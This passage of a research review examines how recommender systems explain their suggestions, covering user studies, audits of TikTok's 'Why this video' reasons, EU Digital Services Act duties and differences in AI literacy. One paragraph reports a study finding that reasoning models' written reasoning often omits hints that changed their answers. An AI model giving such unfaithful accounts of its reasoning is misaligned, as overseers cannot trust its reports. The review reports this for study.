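These are also opinions about persuasiveness, since nobody checked whether participants went on to play the artist. Most participants seem to have known the artists already, as they rated the recommendations only 2.1 out of 7 for novelty. Persuading a U2 listener to play U2 is a weak test of an explanation, and someone who has never listened to jazz might need a different reason to try it.

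The study also has some evidence on combining reasons, which an explanation crediting several actors would have to do. For another artist, participants saw all the available explanations together and ranked the ones they found interesting. Almost 40% ranked none, which the researchers suspect may result from how they set up the task. The rest ranked 4.32 on average, and the researchers recommend showing three or four at most. This measures how many reasons people are willing to look at, but doesn't show that four work better than one or that people understand how the reasons fit together.

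For a third artist, participants compared the same three reasons presented as text, a Venn diagram and two kinds of branching diagram. They found the text most convincing. Similarly, illustrations did not help in the eye-tracking experiment on joint explanations.

### Trust in a label

*User Trust in Recommendation Systems* (Liao, Sundar and Walther, 2022) is the cleanest comparison of own-history and peer explanations, because its groups differed only in how the recommender was described. The 226 participants answered a questionnaire and then used a film recommender. Some read that it matched films to their own preferences, others that it relied on people with similar tastes, and others that it used demographic details such as age and gender. In each group, some people got good recommendations and some got bad ones.

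*Subtle signals can influence whether people trust online recommendations* (Penn State, 2022) compares three descriptions of a film recommender. People trusted it most when they read that it relied on similar users, less when it relied on their own preferences, and least when it relied on demographics. The similar-users description came first whether the films were good or bad. The films did not differ between the descriptions, so the extra trust must have come from the wording.

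Crediting other users was clearly the most persuasive explanation, but the result is less encouraging for calibrated trust, because it raised trust in the bad recommender too. People may still have been able to tell good films from bad. They may have trusted the good recommender more under every description, with the mention of other people raising trust in both recommenders by a similar amount.

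Liao and colleagues also found that participants tended to credit themselves for good recommendations and blame the system for bad ones. This is some evidence against the worry that "because you watched" makes people blame themselves for a bad feed. But these participants had only filled in a questionnaire, and someone whose feed reflects years of viewing might feel more responsible for it. The result also doesn't show whether people blamed the algorithm or the company, since "the system" could mean either.

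The fitness-plan experiment that Feng and colleagues summarise found the opposite ranking, with explanations based on people's own behaviour ahead of those based on their friends' activity. The two results are compatible because friends can find out about each other's exercise habits, a privacy problem that doesn't arise with anonymous film fans.

### Describing the item instead

Explanations can also describe the item and mostly leave out who caused the recommendation. In *On the Use of Feature-based Collaborative Explanations*, Naveed, Loepp and Ziegler (2020) tested such explanations with digital cameras, whose features matter more than a song's. Twenty students used two recommenders. The first asked them to rate cameras, then suggested similar ones and showed how other people had rated those suggestions. The second asked which features they wanted, found users with similar wishes, and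 compared each suggested camera with the features they had chosen.

| Average score out of 5 | Based on rated cameras | Based on chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of explanations | 2.71 | 4.47 |
| Transparency | 2.76 | 4.23 |
| Support for the decision | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Trust | 3.19 | 3.52 |

All the differences except the one in trust were statistically significant. However, besides having different explanations, the second recommender suggested cameras that participants considered better and gave participants more to adjust.

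In a follow-up with 73 people, Naveed and colleagues compared the feature-based system with one that matched cameras to the chosen features without using other people's preferences. Participants viewed both about equally favourably. The improvement in the first experiment therefore probably came from the features, and mentioning similar users added little that people noticed.

Ahmad, Hellgren and Said (2025), in *Tell Me the Good Stuff*, asked whether a description of a film should mention its drawbacks. Their 129 participants each read eight explanations for popular films. Half were one-sided, with only attractive features. The other half were two-sided and ended with a mild drawback, such as graphic violence. One-sided explanations scored higher on all four measures, each on a five-point scale:

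| | One-sided | Two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 3.38 | 3.02 |
| Trust | 3.31 | 2.99 |
| Perceived transparency | 3.80 | 3.48 |
| Perceived effectiveness | 3.44 | 3.18 |

The researchers meant these explanations to describe only the film, which would make them an alternative to all four kinds of attribution. But the published examples also credit the current user, adding that the features "match movies you've watched before". This credit had no basis, because the participants all rated the same popular films and the researchers had not looked at anyone's history. Participants still gave the one-sided explanations 3.80 out of 5 for understanding why the film was recommended.

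I would expect the measure of effectiveness to matter most here, and it is the weakest of the four.

Ahmad and colleagues asked participants whether they had enough information to assess the film. Unlike Bilgic and Mooney, they didn't compare participants' expectations with a later rating. One participant wrote that when an explanation ends on a negative, "instantly I check out and don't really want to watch it". If the drawback was violence and that person dislikes violent films, mentioning it helped them decide. The drawback always came last, so Ahmad and colleagues can't tell whether people objected to hearing about it at all or to hearing about it at the end.

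### Explanations from four real platforms

*Understanding the “Why”* (Alam, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) compared the "Why am I seeing this?" explanations of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X in a vignette experiment, in which people respond to described situations instead of their own feeds. The 120 participants judged how understandable, clear and actionable the explanations were, and reported their trust, satisfaction and scepticism.

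People who knew more about algorithms rated the explanations more favourably, and this mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. They may have been able to fill in what a short explanation leaves out. But the researchers couldn't assign people different levels of knowledge, so something that goes with it, such as enthusiasm for technology, could account for the higher ratings.

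Participants were generally satisfied with the explanations, yet many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. These views are compatible, though Alam and colleagues call them a paradox. Someone can find "this video is popular in your region" clear and still suspect that it leaves out the company's role in the recommendation. TikTok's boosted videos show that this suspicion can be right.

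The experiment can't rank the four actors because it compared platforms, and a platform can credit different actors in different explanations. For instance, TikTok's button can cite either the user's own interactions or what is popular nearby.

### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Actors credited in the conditions | Sample | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilgic and Mooney | Current user (keywords, influence list); other users (neighbour chart) | 34, books | Rating from the explanation compared with a later rating | The neighbour chart oversold books; the other two were right on average |
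| Gedikli and colleagues | Other users (rating counts); none (plain tag cloud); current user (personalised tag cloud) | 105, films | The same comparison, plus time, transparency and satisfaction | Tag clouds were more accurate but slower; counts oversold |
| Kouki and colleagues | Current user, other users, or both | 198, music | Stated persuasiveness | Reasons that named a familiar artist did best |
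| Liao and colleagues | Current user (preferences or demographics); other users | 226, films | Trust and responsibility | Similar users won, whatever the quality of the films |
| Naveed and colleagues | Current user and other users, with or without item features | 20, cameras | Explanation quality, transparency, trust | Features helped, with no significant gain in trust |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Current user in name only; the drawback varied | 129, films | Satisfaction, trust, perceived transparency and effectiveness | One-sided explanations did better |
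| Alam and colleagues | Not separated by actor | 120, social media | Understandability, trust, scepticism and others | Knowledge of algorithms mattered more than platform or style |

Studies disagree partly because they measure different outcomes. Explanations that cite other people's ratings can make an item more attractive but also make its quality harder to judge, so they do well in a study of persuasion and badly in a study of accuracy.

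That can't be the whole reason, because explanations citing similar users did well in Herlocker's study of persuasion and badly in Kouki's. The wording probably matters too. Herlocker's histogram summarised the ratings of many people. Kouki's sentence named up to three strangers without indicating how much they liked the artist. Liao's participants read about a method that relied on people like them, but saw no individuals. All three explanations credit "similar users" but give readers quite different reasons to care, so a result about one is weak evidence about the others.

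The domain also matters. A bad film wastes an evening at most, and viewers can switch it off. Ahmad and colleagues cite earlier work in which people welcomed two-sided explanations of hotels, where a mistake matters more. Camera buyers have similar reasons to want details. YouTube recommendations are closer to film recommendations, but a feed makes hundreds of small choices for the viewer. None of these experiments followed people using such a feed for weeks.

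The studies also differ in how realistic they were. Kouki's participants got recommendations based on their own profiles, while Ahmad's judged the style of sentences about films that had not been recommended to them. Kouki also showed each person every type of explanation, which invites comparisons that a viewer would not make at home. Liao's participants each saw a single description, which is closer to ordinary use.

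### No test of all four actors

No known experiment compares all four actors side by side, though one may exist. Most direct comparisons are between the current user and other users. The algorithm appears less often, for example in Herlocker's study, which compared figures on the system's past accuracy with similar users' ratings. None of the comparisons in the table includes the company's decisions or commercial interests. The News Feed experiment comes closest but doesn't test them directly, so ranking the company first or last among the four would be a guess.

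## Are the explanations that platforms show true, and do people notice when they are not?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the explanations and knew how they had made them. On a real service, the company writes them, and outsiders see only the result. Someone who reads "You commented on similar videos" can check it against their memory, but can't see whether their comments influenced the recommendation. To check such explanations, researchers need accounts whose whole history they know, which one team has built for TikTok.

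### What the main services display

TikTok viewers can open "Why this video" by tapping the share panel and then a question mark icon. When TikTok launched the feature, it wrote that "technical models" power its recommendations, so it had tried to make the details easier to understand by breaking them down into reasons. The reasons viewers read are therefore a translation of what the models calculate, and the announcement doesn't describe how that translation works. According to Social Media Today, the prompt tells viewers only that the reasons "may include" the ones listed.

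Other services have announced similar features:

| Feature and launch year | What it shows | Actor credited | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, "Why this video" (2022) | The viewer's interactions, accounts they follow or might follow, recent or popular posts in their region | Current user, other users | One video |
| Facebook, "Why am I seeing this post?" (2019) | The viewer's link to whoever posted, how often they interact with such posts, the post's popularity | Current user, other users | One post |
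| YouTube, a note under some videos from unfamiliar channels (2019) | What viewers with similar interests watch | Other users | One video |
| Instagram, "Your Algorithm" for its Reels videos (2025) | Topics that Instagram thinks the viewer likes, which they can change | Current user | The whole Reels feed |

The table describes the features as each company announced them at launch, and companies can reword or withdraw them at any time. None of the four features mentions a decision by the company. Instagram's has "algorithm" in its title, but the word "your" more or less presents the algorithm as the viewer's own, and the list underneath describes the viewer.

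TikTok's reasons also leave out collaborative filtering, which the service uses. Netsafe's *Control your scroll on TikTok*, a leaflet for the app's users, lists "content enjoyed by others with shared interests" among the things the recommender learns from. The reasons announced in 2022 mention other people only through what is popular in the region. If TikTok recommended the jazz concert because other tennis fans had enjoyed it, none of those reasons would fit very well.

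A journalist for dot.LA tried the feature over the Christmas holidays, just after its launch. Some videos had no explanation. A recipe for Christmas sangria came with two reasons, "you shared similar videos" and "this video is popular in your country". The journalist did send recipes to friends, so the first reason was plausible, but someone with an ordinary account can't check whether it was the real one.

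### An account that never commented

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts (sockpuppets) to collect a large number of TikTok videos and their explanations. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025) lists the accounts' behaviours as no engagement, liking, sharing and following. Because programs controlled the accounts, Mousavi and colleagues had a full record of what each had done. They compared the explanations with this record and with each video's metadata to see how accurate and comprehensive the explanations were.

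The study found two problems with TikTok's explanations. Some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country", always appeared, and many of the personal reasons didn't match what the accounts had done. TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of all the videos it recommended to one account that had never posted a comment.

The generic reasons may well be true, but a reason that appears every time can't help anyone understand why they got this video and not another. The tennis viewer would see the same reason under the jazz concert, the Wimbledon highlights and a cookery video.

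The comment finding is more serious because an account with no comments hasn't commented on similar videos, however loosely TikTok measures similarity. The words "may include" leave open whether the comments influenced the recommendation, but they still imply that the comments exist.

A false reason like this makes the true ones less useful to people who do comment. Suppose that 10 of the 100 videos in someone's feed resemble videos they have commented on, and that TikTok shows the sentence under all 10 and under 34% of the other 90, or about 31. The viewer would see the sentence about 41 times, and it would be true about a quarter of the time. The 34% comes from a single account, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how little a viewer could learn from the sentence even if it appeared every time it was true.

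The audit can also show only that an explanation is wrong, when it contradicts the account's history, and can't confirm that one is right. If an account that has liked football videos is shown another with the explanation "You liked similar videos", the explanation passes, even though the likes may have played no part in the recommendation. The share of explanations that give a wrong reason is therefore at least as high as the share that fail the check.

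### Would an audit find the same thing today?

The results date from some time between December 2022, when TikTok announced the feature, and May 2024, when Mousavi and colleagues published them. TikTok may have corrected the sentence about comments since then, and findings from audits of this app have often gone out of date.

In January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues tried to repeat earlier TikTok audits. They ran pairs of automated accounts through four sessions of 250 videos each. In every pair, one account was a control and the other differed in one respect, such as its location, how long it watched, or whether it liked videos or followed their creators. The work took five months, partly because TikTok had changed its website since the original studies.

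An earlier audit had found that following an account had the largest effect on the feed. In 2025, watching videos had the largest effect, and watching a video for longer or more than once increased it. Some findings could also change completely with a different measure of personalisation.

The researchers then used European data protection law to request the data that TikTok held on their accounts. The data suggested that the recommender may have ignored those accounts' likes and follows in some tests. On the website, following didn't seem to work even for accounts that weren't automated.

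This could explain some of the explanation audit's findings but not others. If an automated account liked 50 videos and TikTok never mentioned it, TikTok may have discarded the likes. But discarding activity can't explain why TikTok cited comments that the accounts never made. TikTok may still treat suspected automated accounts differently, and real people may have received better explanations.

Mosnar and colleagues borrowed some measures from the explanation audit but didn't check the explanations again, and no newer audit seems to have done so. The 2026 audit by Kaplan and colleagues tested TikTok's controls, but their method of copying an account's history to new accounts would also work very well for testing explanations. Researchers could make two copies of an account and comment on cooking videos from only one. If "You commented on similar videos" then appeared equally often on both,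 it would be very unlikely that comments trigger it.

### How a false reason could arise

Nobody outside TikTok knows why TikTok showed this sentence to an account without comments. The following three explanations are conjectures, though each fits something known about recommender systems.

The simplest possible cause of a false explanation is a template whose trigger is too broad. TikTok's announcement groups watching, liking, sharing, commenting and searching as "user interactions". If the program records only that a user interacted with similar videos, and then picks a sentence from that group, a user who only watched them could be told that they had commented. If this is the cause, the false sentence should appear on accounts that watch or like videos, but not on a new account that hasn't done anything.

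A second possibility is that the system presents a prediction as something the viewer has done. Ranking models often estimate how likely a viewer is to comment on a video, and a high estimate can move the video up the feed. The system could then show "you commented" when it had only predicted a comment. This error would be most common under videos that viewers in general often comment on.

The third is after-the-fact generation, a black-box approach in which a program finds a suitable reason after the model has chosen the video. This alone wouldn't lead the program to cite a comment that doesn't exist, since a careful program would check the account's history first, but it would produce many reasons that are true but irrelevant to the model's choice.

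None of these requires that anyone at TikTok meant to mislead people. The second and third would be hard to fix by rewording the explanation, because it would still not be reliably connected to the cause of the recommendation.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models make it easy to write explanations after a recommendation has been made, and their text is much more convincing than a template. A model that receives a person's history and a film that another program has chosen can nearly always find something the two have in common. The film descriptions that compared *Interstellar* with *Gladiator* came about in roughly this way.

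A language model that makes the recommendation itself could in principle explain its reasons accurately, but researchers have found that it often doesn't. In Hou, Wang and Kang's experiment, the model without special training did little better than chance at citing the purchases behind its claims.

Research outside recommendation points the same way. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39%. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, so these figures may not hold for current ones. But the experiment shows that a model can write a long, sensible argument that leaves out what decided its answer.

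A designer can reduce the problem by running a removal test first and giving the language model only the items that passed, so that the model only has to describe the cause. Its description can still be wrong. Cahlik and colleagues found that when models condensed lists of removed films into phrases, the phrases fitted about half of the films.

### Do people notice an empty reason?

People who never comment would probably notice if a platform said it had recommended a video because of their comments. Most false explanations are harder to notice, because few people remember every video they liked last month, and nobody can tell from their own feed what is popular in their country.

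In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Malin Eiband and colleagues tested whether people need an explanation to have any content. Thirty people used a prototype that recommended food. One group got no explanations, one got real ones, and one got "placebic" explanations, which have the form of a reason but give no information. "We recommend this concert because our algorithm selected it for you" would be an example. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust.

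This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the study had only about ten people in each group. It had a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was around 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large. Real explanations could have been considerably better than empty ones, and the study could still have missed it.

The idea comes from a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, in which someone asked to jump the queue for a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if they heard a real one, and 93% if they heard only the empty reason "because I have to make copies". When the request was large, 24% agreed with no reason, 42% with a real one, and 24% with the empty one. People seem to check a reason more carefully when more depends on it. Little depends on which video someone watches next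 in a feed, so an empty reason might well be enough there.

Ahmad and colleagues' participants also gave fairly high ratings to explanations that cited a viewing history the researchers had never looked at. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the claim was true, so some may have noticed that it was false and ignored this.

### Do people notice a slanted one?

An explanation can also mislead through the facts it selects, even if every statement in it is true. Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, measured how much this changes what people choose. Their 129 participants, all in the United States, first marked which films in a pool of 400 they had seen and whether they had liked them. The researchers used these answers to rank the unseen films for each person. They then asked each person 12 times to choose among three films, one each from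 the top, middle and bottom third of their ranking.

Each film came with its title, poster and synopsis, and in most of the choices also with four short points taken from viewers' reviews, such as "full of action" or "predictable". A balanced text had two points in favour and two against. In eight of the 12 choices, the researchers slanted the text for one randomly chosen film, using three or four points on the same side. The table shows how often people picked a film when its own text was balanced or slanted:

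| Film's place in the person's ranking | All texts balanced | Slanted in favour | Slanted against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle third | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Bottom third | 32% | 38% | 21% |

Each choice was among three films, so the average film was picked a third of the time. The column averages are about 43% for films with a favourable text and 29% for films with an unfavourable one. A film from the bottom third with a favourable text was picked about as often (38%) as one from the top third with an unfavourable text (37%).

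Most of the individual changes are uncertain, with margins of error of seven to nine percentage points. The middle film did slightly better with a text slanted against it than with a balanced one. The difference is clearest in the bottom row, where the ranges for the two slants do not quite overlap.

Balog and colleagues also compared two formats. Half of the slanted texts were lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons, and in the other half a language model had turned the same points into sentences. The lists influenced people more, even though four thumbs-up icons in a row make a slant easier to see. For films from the bottom third, the gap between a favourable and an unfavourable slant was 21 percentage points with lists and 12 with sentences. Even participants who noticed that a text was one-sided had no way to tell whether the film had no drawbacks or the researchers had removed them,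 so it was sensible to choose the film that looked better.

The experiment therefore measured how the texts influenced people's choices, but not whether people noticed the slant. Because their choices shifted, at least some people must have missed the slant or not fully allowed for it. The texts also described films and gave no reasons for recommending them. It's a reasonable guess that people would be swayed as easily by an explanation that left out one of the parties involved, such as a company that boosted the video, but the experiment didn't test this.

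### Letting people run their own tests

People would catch more false explanations if they could run experiments. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Why am I seeing this*, built a tool for this and tested it on advertisements. A woman who suspects that she sees jewellery advertisements because of her gender can create several fictional people who differ mainly in gender. The tool writes a browsing history and weekly schedule for each person, visits websites as that person, and collects the advertisements. A language model then sorts the results so the user can compare them.

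Fifteen people used the tool to test their suspicions and generally liked it. However, when a language model invents a man and a woman, it may also give them different hobbies and shopping habits, and the researchers' reviewers noticed some stereotyping. A difference in advertisements could then come from the hobbies rather than gender. The approach would also be harder to apply to a feed like TikTok's, where a fictional person would have to watch videos for some time before the recommendations became meaningful.

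### What EU law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act is the main law that requires platforms to explain their recommendations. Under Article 27, online platforms must set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must explain why the service suggests certain information, including at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also describe any options for changing the parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranking takes place.

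Article 38 also requires the largest services to offer at least one version of each recommender that isn't based on profiling. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, explains that the European Commission can designate a service as "very large" if 10% of the EU's population visit it monthly. The Commission supervises these services, and national authorities supervise the rest. The designated services include TikTok and services from Meta and Google, and the Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026.

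Neither article requires platforms to give a reason for each item. Terms and conditions are the same for everyone, so Article 27 requires a global explanation. By contrast, Article 26 requires platforms to tell people, for each advertisement, that it is an advertisement, who paid for it, and the main parameters that determined who would see it. The tennis viewer would be entitled to know if the jazz festival had paid YouTube to promote the concert, but not if YouTube's own staff had boosted it for nothing.

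Article 27 goes further than the buttons in one respect, because it requires platforms to give reasons for the relative importance of their parameters. Read literally, it would require a service that ranks mostly by expected viewing time to say why viewing time matters most. An honest answer might mention advertising income, which would be an organisation explanation, but a company could probably satisfy the wording with a sentence about what viewers enjoy.

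People in the EU can also use the version without profiling to roughly check an explanation themselves. If a video appears in both feeds, the viewer's profile probably wasn't necessary for it, regardless of the explanation shown. If it appears only in the personalised feed, that is weaker evidence, because feeds change from one minute to the next.

A platform might break the law by giving a false reason, even though it doesn't have to give one at all. Article 25 forbids interfaces that deceive or manipulate users in ways that distort their decisions. For example, someone who wrongly believes that their comments caused a recommendation might stop commenting but keep watching, which would do little to change what they are recommended. No regulator seems to have tried this argument.

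### Where enforcement stands

As of early December 2026, two early-stage cases come close to testing the rules on explaining recommendations. On 5 May 2026, Ireland's media regulator opened two investigations into Facebook and Instagram under Articles 25 and 27. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), the regulator is concerned that manipulative design may stop people from choosing a feed without profiling. This concern is about the choice of feed, not what either service tells people.

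The other case concerns Shein, an online shop. After asking Shein for information three times, the Commission opened proceedings in February 2026 that cover, among other things, the transparency of its recommender systems. *DSA tracker #8* quotes the Commission's summary of Shein's duties, which are to disclose the systems' main parameters and to provide an easily accessible option without profiling.

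The larger cases about recommenders concern harm. On 5 November 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's feed breaches the Act through a "rabbit hole effect" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). According to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), the Commission objects that when someone repeatedly watches videos about weight loss or body image, the system treats this as interest and recommends more. TikTok disputes the finding. "You watched similar videos" could be an accurate explanation for every video in such a feed, so making explanations true wouldn't settle this case.

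The European Commission has also extended its investigation of how X manages the risks of its recommender, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). In July 2026 it objected to several features of Facebook and Instagram that it considered addictive, including personalised recommendations, according to MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026).

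A preliminary finding doesn't oblige a company to change anything. The company can inspect the European Commission's file and reply in writing. The Commission can issue a decision and a fine only if it confirms its view. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide annual turnover. No case known so far depends on whether the reason shown beside a recommended video was true.

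## Which users do explanations help?

Even a true explanation helps only people who can make sense of it, and non-experts vary widely in what they know about recommender systems. To find out how widely, Wang analysed a June 2021 survey of 1,088 people in the Netherlands, aged 16 to 92, about the AI behind news and entertainment sites. It covered three things:

- **Knowledge:** People judged four statements true or false, such as whether these sites show everyone the same content.
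- **Skills:** They rated themselves on six abilities, such as finding the setting that turns personalisation off.
- **Attitudes:** They rated how much they liked having content adjusted to their interests.

Wang then used latent class analysis, a statistical method for grouping people who gave similar answers, and found five groups among the 1,059 people with complete data.

| Group | Share of sample | Right answers out of 4 | Skills (1–5) | Attitude (1–5) | Average age | Secondary education or less |
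|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average users | 44% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 49 | 16% |
| Expert advocates | 25% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 42 | 9% |
| Expert sceptics | 15% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 56 | 22% |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 62 | 42% |
| Neutral unskilled | 7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 58 | 42% |

The "expert sceptics" stand out because they gave personalisation the lowest possible rating. They are not really experts, since their knowledge and skills did not differ significantly from those of average users.

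The two unskilled groups rated themselves at the bottom of the skills scale. They were older than average users and had less education. After adjusting for age, gender and privacy skills, the odds of being an unskilled sceptic rather than an average user were 3.4 times as high for people with little education as for highly educated people. People who knew how to protect their privacy online, for example by deleting their browsing history, were less likely to be in either unskilled group. Gender made no significant difference.

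A second survey of 1,425 people five months later found both unskilled groups and the expert sceptics again, but not the other two groups. The exact share of people in each group is uncertain, partly because Wang says in one place that the first sample was less educated than the Dutch population and in another that it was more educated. Both surveys predate ChatGPT. Many more people have used AI since then, but chatting with a language model doesn't teach them how YouTube chooses the videos on their home page.

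### Who takes part in the experiments

People from the two unskilled groups probably rarely take part in research on explanations. In *Whom do Explanations Serve?*, Wardatzky, Inel and colleagues (2024) reviewed 158 user studies of recommender explanations from 124 papers and found that participants came mostly from particular groups that don't necessarily represent the recommenders' users. Only 114 of the studies recorded participants' ages. Many researchers recruit through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, whose workers are on average younger and have higher incomes than other people in their country.

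Recruiting at random would be fairer but more expensive, because the two unskilled groups made up only 16% of the Dutch sample. A researcher who wanted 200 people from these groups would need about 1,240 participants.

### An experiment with news recommendations

In a later online experiment, Wang tested whether AI competence affects how much people gain from an explanation. The participants were a quota sample of the Dutch population, meaning recruiters filled a set number of places for each of several groups. Some participants read a text-only joint explanation of news recommendations, and others read no explanation.

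Wang reports that the explanation improved both perceived and objective understanding on average. People with more knowledge, greater skills and more positive attitudes gained most, and in some cases they also trusted the system more. Less competent people generally showed no comparable gain in understanding, and their trust and attitudes hardly changed. They also understood the recommender less well to begin with, so the explanation seems to have widened the gap between the two groups.

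How much it widened the gap is not yet public. The chapter of Wang's thesis that describes the experiment in full is under embargo until May 2028, and the published chapters give neither the number of participants nor the effect sizes. "No comparable gain" could therefore mean a small gain or none.

A study that reported only the average would not show this difference. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explanation raises competent people's average score on a five-question quiz from 3.5 to 4.2, but raises less competent people's only from 2.0 to 2.1. If 16% of the participants are less competent, the average gain is 0.6 questions, even though the gap between the groups has grown from 1.5 to 2.1.

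Wang uses theories of learning and persuasion to explain why competence should matter. People absorb new information more easily when it connects to what they already know. "We compared this article with your profile" means more to someone who knows the site keeps a profile. Readers also need a reason to work through an explanation, and someone who dislikes personalisation may not care how it works. In the eye-tracking experiment, people who looked at explanations for longer understood more, so readers who give up early would learn less.

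Competence may not be the cause, though. The least competent people in the survey were also older and less educated, and age or education could affect how someone reads a paragraph on a screen or answers a quiz about it.

### HR managers and a ranking of job applicants

The less competent participants in the news experiment may have gained little, but in another experiment some people understood less after seeing an explanation. Kalff and Simbeck (2025), in *Explained, yet misunderstood*, showed 410 human resources (HR) managers in Germany a dashboard that ranked job applicants. They had copied it from a commercial product, in which the top applicant received an A despite matching the required skills much less well than lower-ranked applicants. The dashboard did not show why.

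Every manager first judged the plain dashboard, and then one of three versions with an explanation:

- "Important features" showed which factors had influenced the results.
- "What if?" gave counterfactuals, describing what would have to change for the result to be different.
- "Ranking criteria" described what the model generally considers important, which makes it a global explanation.

Managers rated how trustworthy, transparent, comprehensible and useful each dashboard was, and whether they could act on it. To measure objective understanding, Kalff and Simbeck asked them about five factual statements, such as whether the person in second place had more suitable skills. Managers could answer "yes", "no" or "you can't tell". The table shows the average number of correct answers before and after the explanation, by how the managers had rated their own AI literacy:

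| Explanation | Low literacy | Medium literacy | High literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Important features | 2.70 → 2.48 | 2.75 → 2.95 | 1.98 → 3.35 (significant) |
| What if? | 2.93 → 2.36 (significant) | 2.59 → 2.32 | 2.29 → 2.55 |
| Ranking criteria | 2.73 → 2.17 (significant) | 2.68 → 2.20 (significant) | 2.48 → 2.04 (significant) |

All three explanations improved managers' opinion of the dashboard, by 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The ranking criteria had the most worrying effect, because they made managers with medium literacy feel better informed while understanding less. These managers rated that dashboard about half a point higher than the plain one but answered about half a question fewer correctly.

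Only the high-literacy managers who saw the important features clearly improved, and their gain is probably smaller than it looks. Before the explanation, they scored 1.98, while the other two high-literacy groups scored 2.29 and 2.48 on the same plain dashboard. Kalff and Simbeck think the low starting score may be due to chance. Measured from the other two groups' average, the gain would still be large, at about 1.0 instead of 1.4.

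Kalff and Simbeck also conclude, less convincingly, that explanations improve opinions only among people with at least medium literacy. Ratings rose by 0.2 to 0.3 points among low-literacy managers and by 0.3 to 0.4 among high-literacy ones, so the two groups reacted fairly similarly. Only the larger rises were statistically significant, but the study had 91 low-literacy managers spread over three explanations, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

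Self-rated literacy may also partly reflect confidence. In all three groups, managers who rated their literacy highly gave fewer correct answers on the plain dashboard than those who rated it low. Wang's survey also relied on self-rated skills, which correlated only modestly (0.34) with the number of correct answers.

No group saw the plain dashboard twice, so tiredness could explain some of the lower scores, but not easily why showing the ranking criteria lowered scores at every level of literacy while showing the important features didn't.

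### Do these results apply to people watching videos?

HR managers are relevant here because they often have no technical training. But they were judging strangers' applications, whereas the tennis viewer can check "because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" against their own memory. The viewer can probably also imagine "If you had not watched these two tennis videos, you would have seen a cookery video" more easily than a manager can imagine a change to a stranger's CV. Managers also have legal and professional reasons to read explanations carefully, while a viewer may barely glance at a line under a video.

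We can therefore learn little about YouTube from the exact scores. The finding most likely to apply there is that an explanation can improve people's opinion of a system without improving their understanding of it.

Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Explainability and User Control on Algorithmic Transparency*, tested something closer to ordinary viewing. They showed 240 people a fictitious short-video platform, with or without explanations and with or without controls. Both explanations and controls made people consider the algorithm more transparent and legitimate, and made them more satisfied with the platform. People's algorithmic literacy made a significant difference only when the platform had at least one of these features. Moon and colleagues interpret this as a new digital divide, in which people benefit unequally from transparency.

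This fits Moon and colleagues' 2026 vignette experiment on four platforms, in which people who knew more about algorithms rated explanations more favourably. But the experiment measured only opinions, so it can't show who understood the platform. It also had eight combinations of explanation, control and literacy, with about 30 people in each if the groups were equal, which is a small number for detecting how three factors work together. In Wang's news experiment, more competent people viewed the recommender more favourably even without an explanation, so the two studies disagree about whether literacy matters only when there is an explanation to interpret.

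### When personal characteristics hardly mattered

Ain, Chatti and colleagues (2026) were more hopeful. In *Visual or Textual*, they concluded that a simple interactive picture works for most people, whatever their personality or expertise. They studied CourseMapper, a learning platform where students mark the concepts they don't understand in a text. The platform then recommends YouTube videos and Wikipedia articles with similar key phrases.

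The visual explanation gave each marked concept a colour. A band beside each video showed how closely the video matched each concept, and participants could hover over or click a coloured phrase to see more detail. The text version gave the same information in sentences and percentages. All 54 participants used both versions, in random order.

| | Text | Visual |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.98 |
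| Perceived transparency (1–5) | 3.85 | 3.94 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.28 | 5.64 |
| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.01 | 4.21 |

Only the differences in trust and satisfaction were statistically significant. Technical expertise, familiarity with charts and enjoyment of hard thinking did not change the results significantly, but a few personality traits did. For example, the visual version increased trust among people with average or high conscientiousness but not among those with low conscientiousness.

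Ain and colleagues compared two explanations and had no group without an explanation, so their result contradicts the HR and news experiments less than it seems to. Experts and novices responded similarly to getting pictures instead of text, but this doesn't show that both groups learned something from either version.

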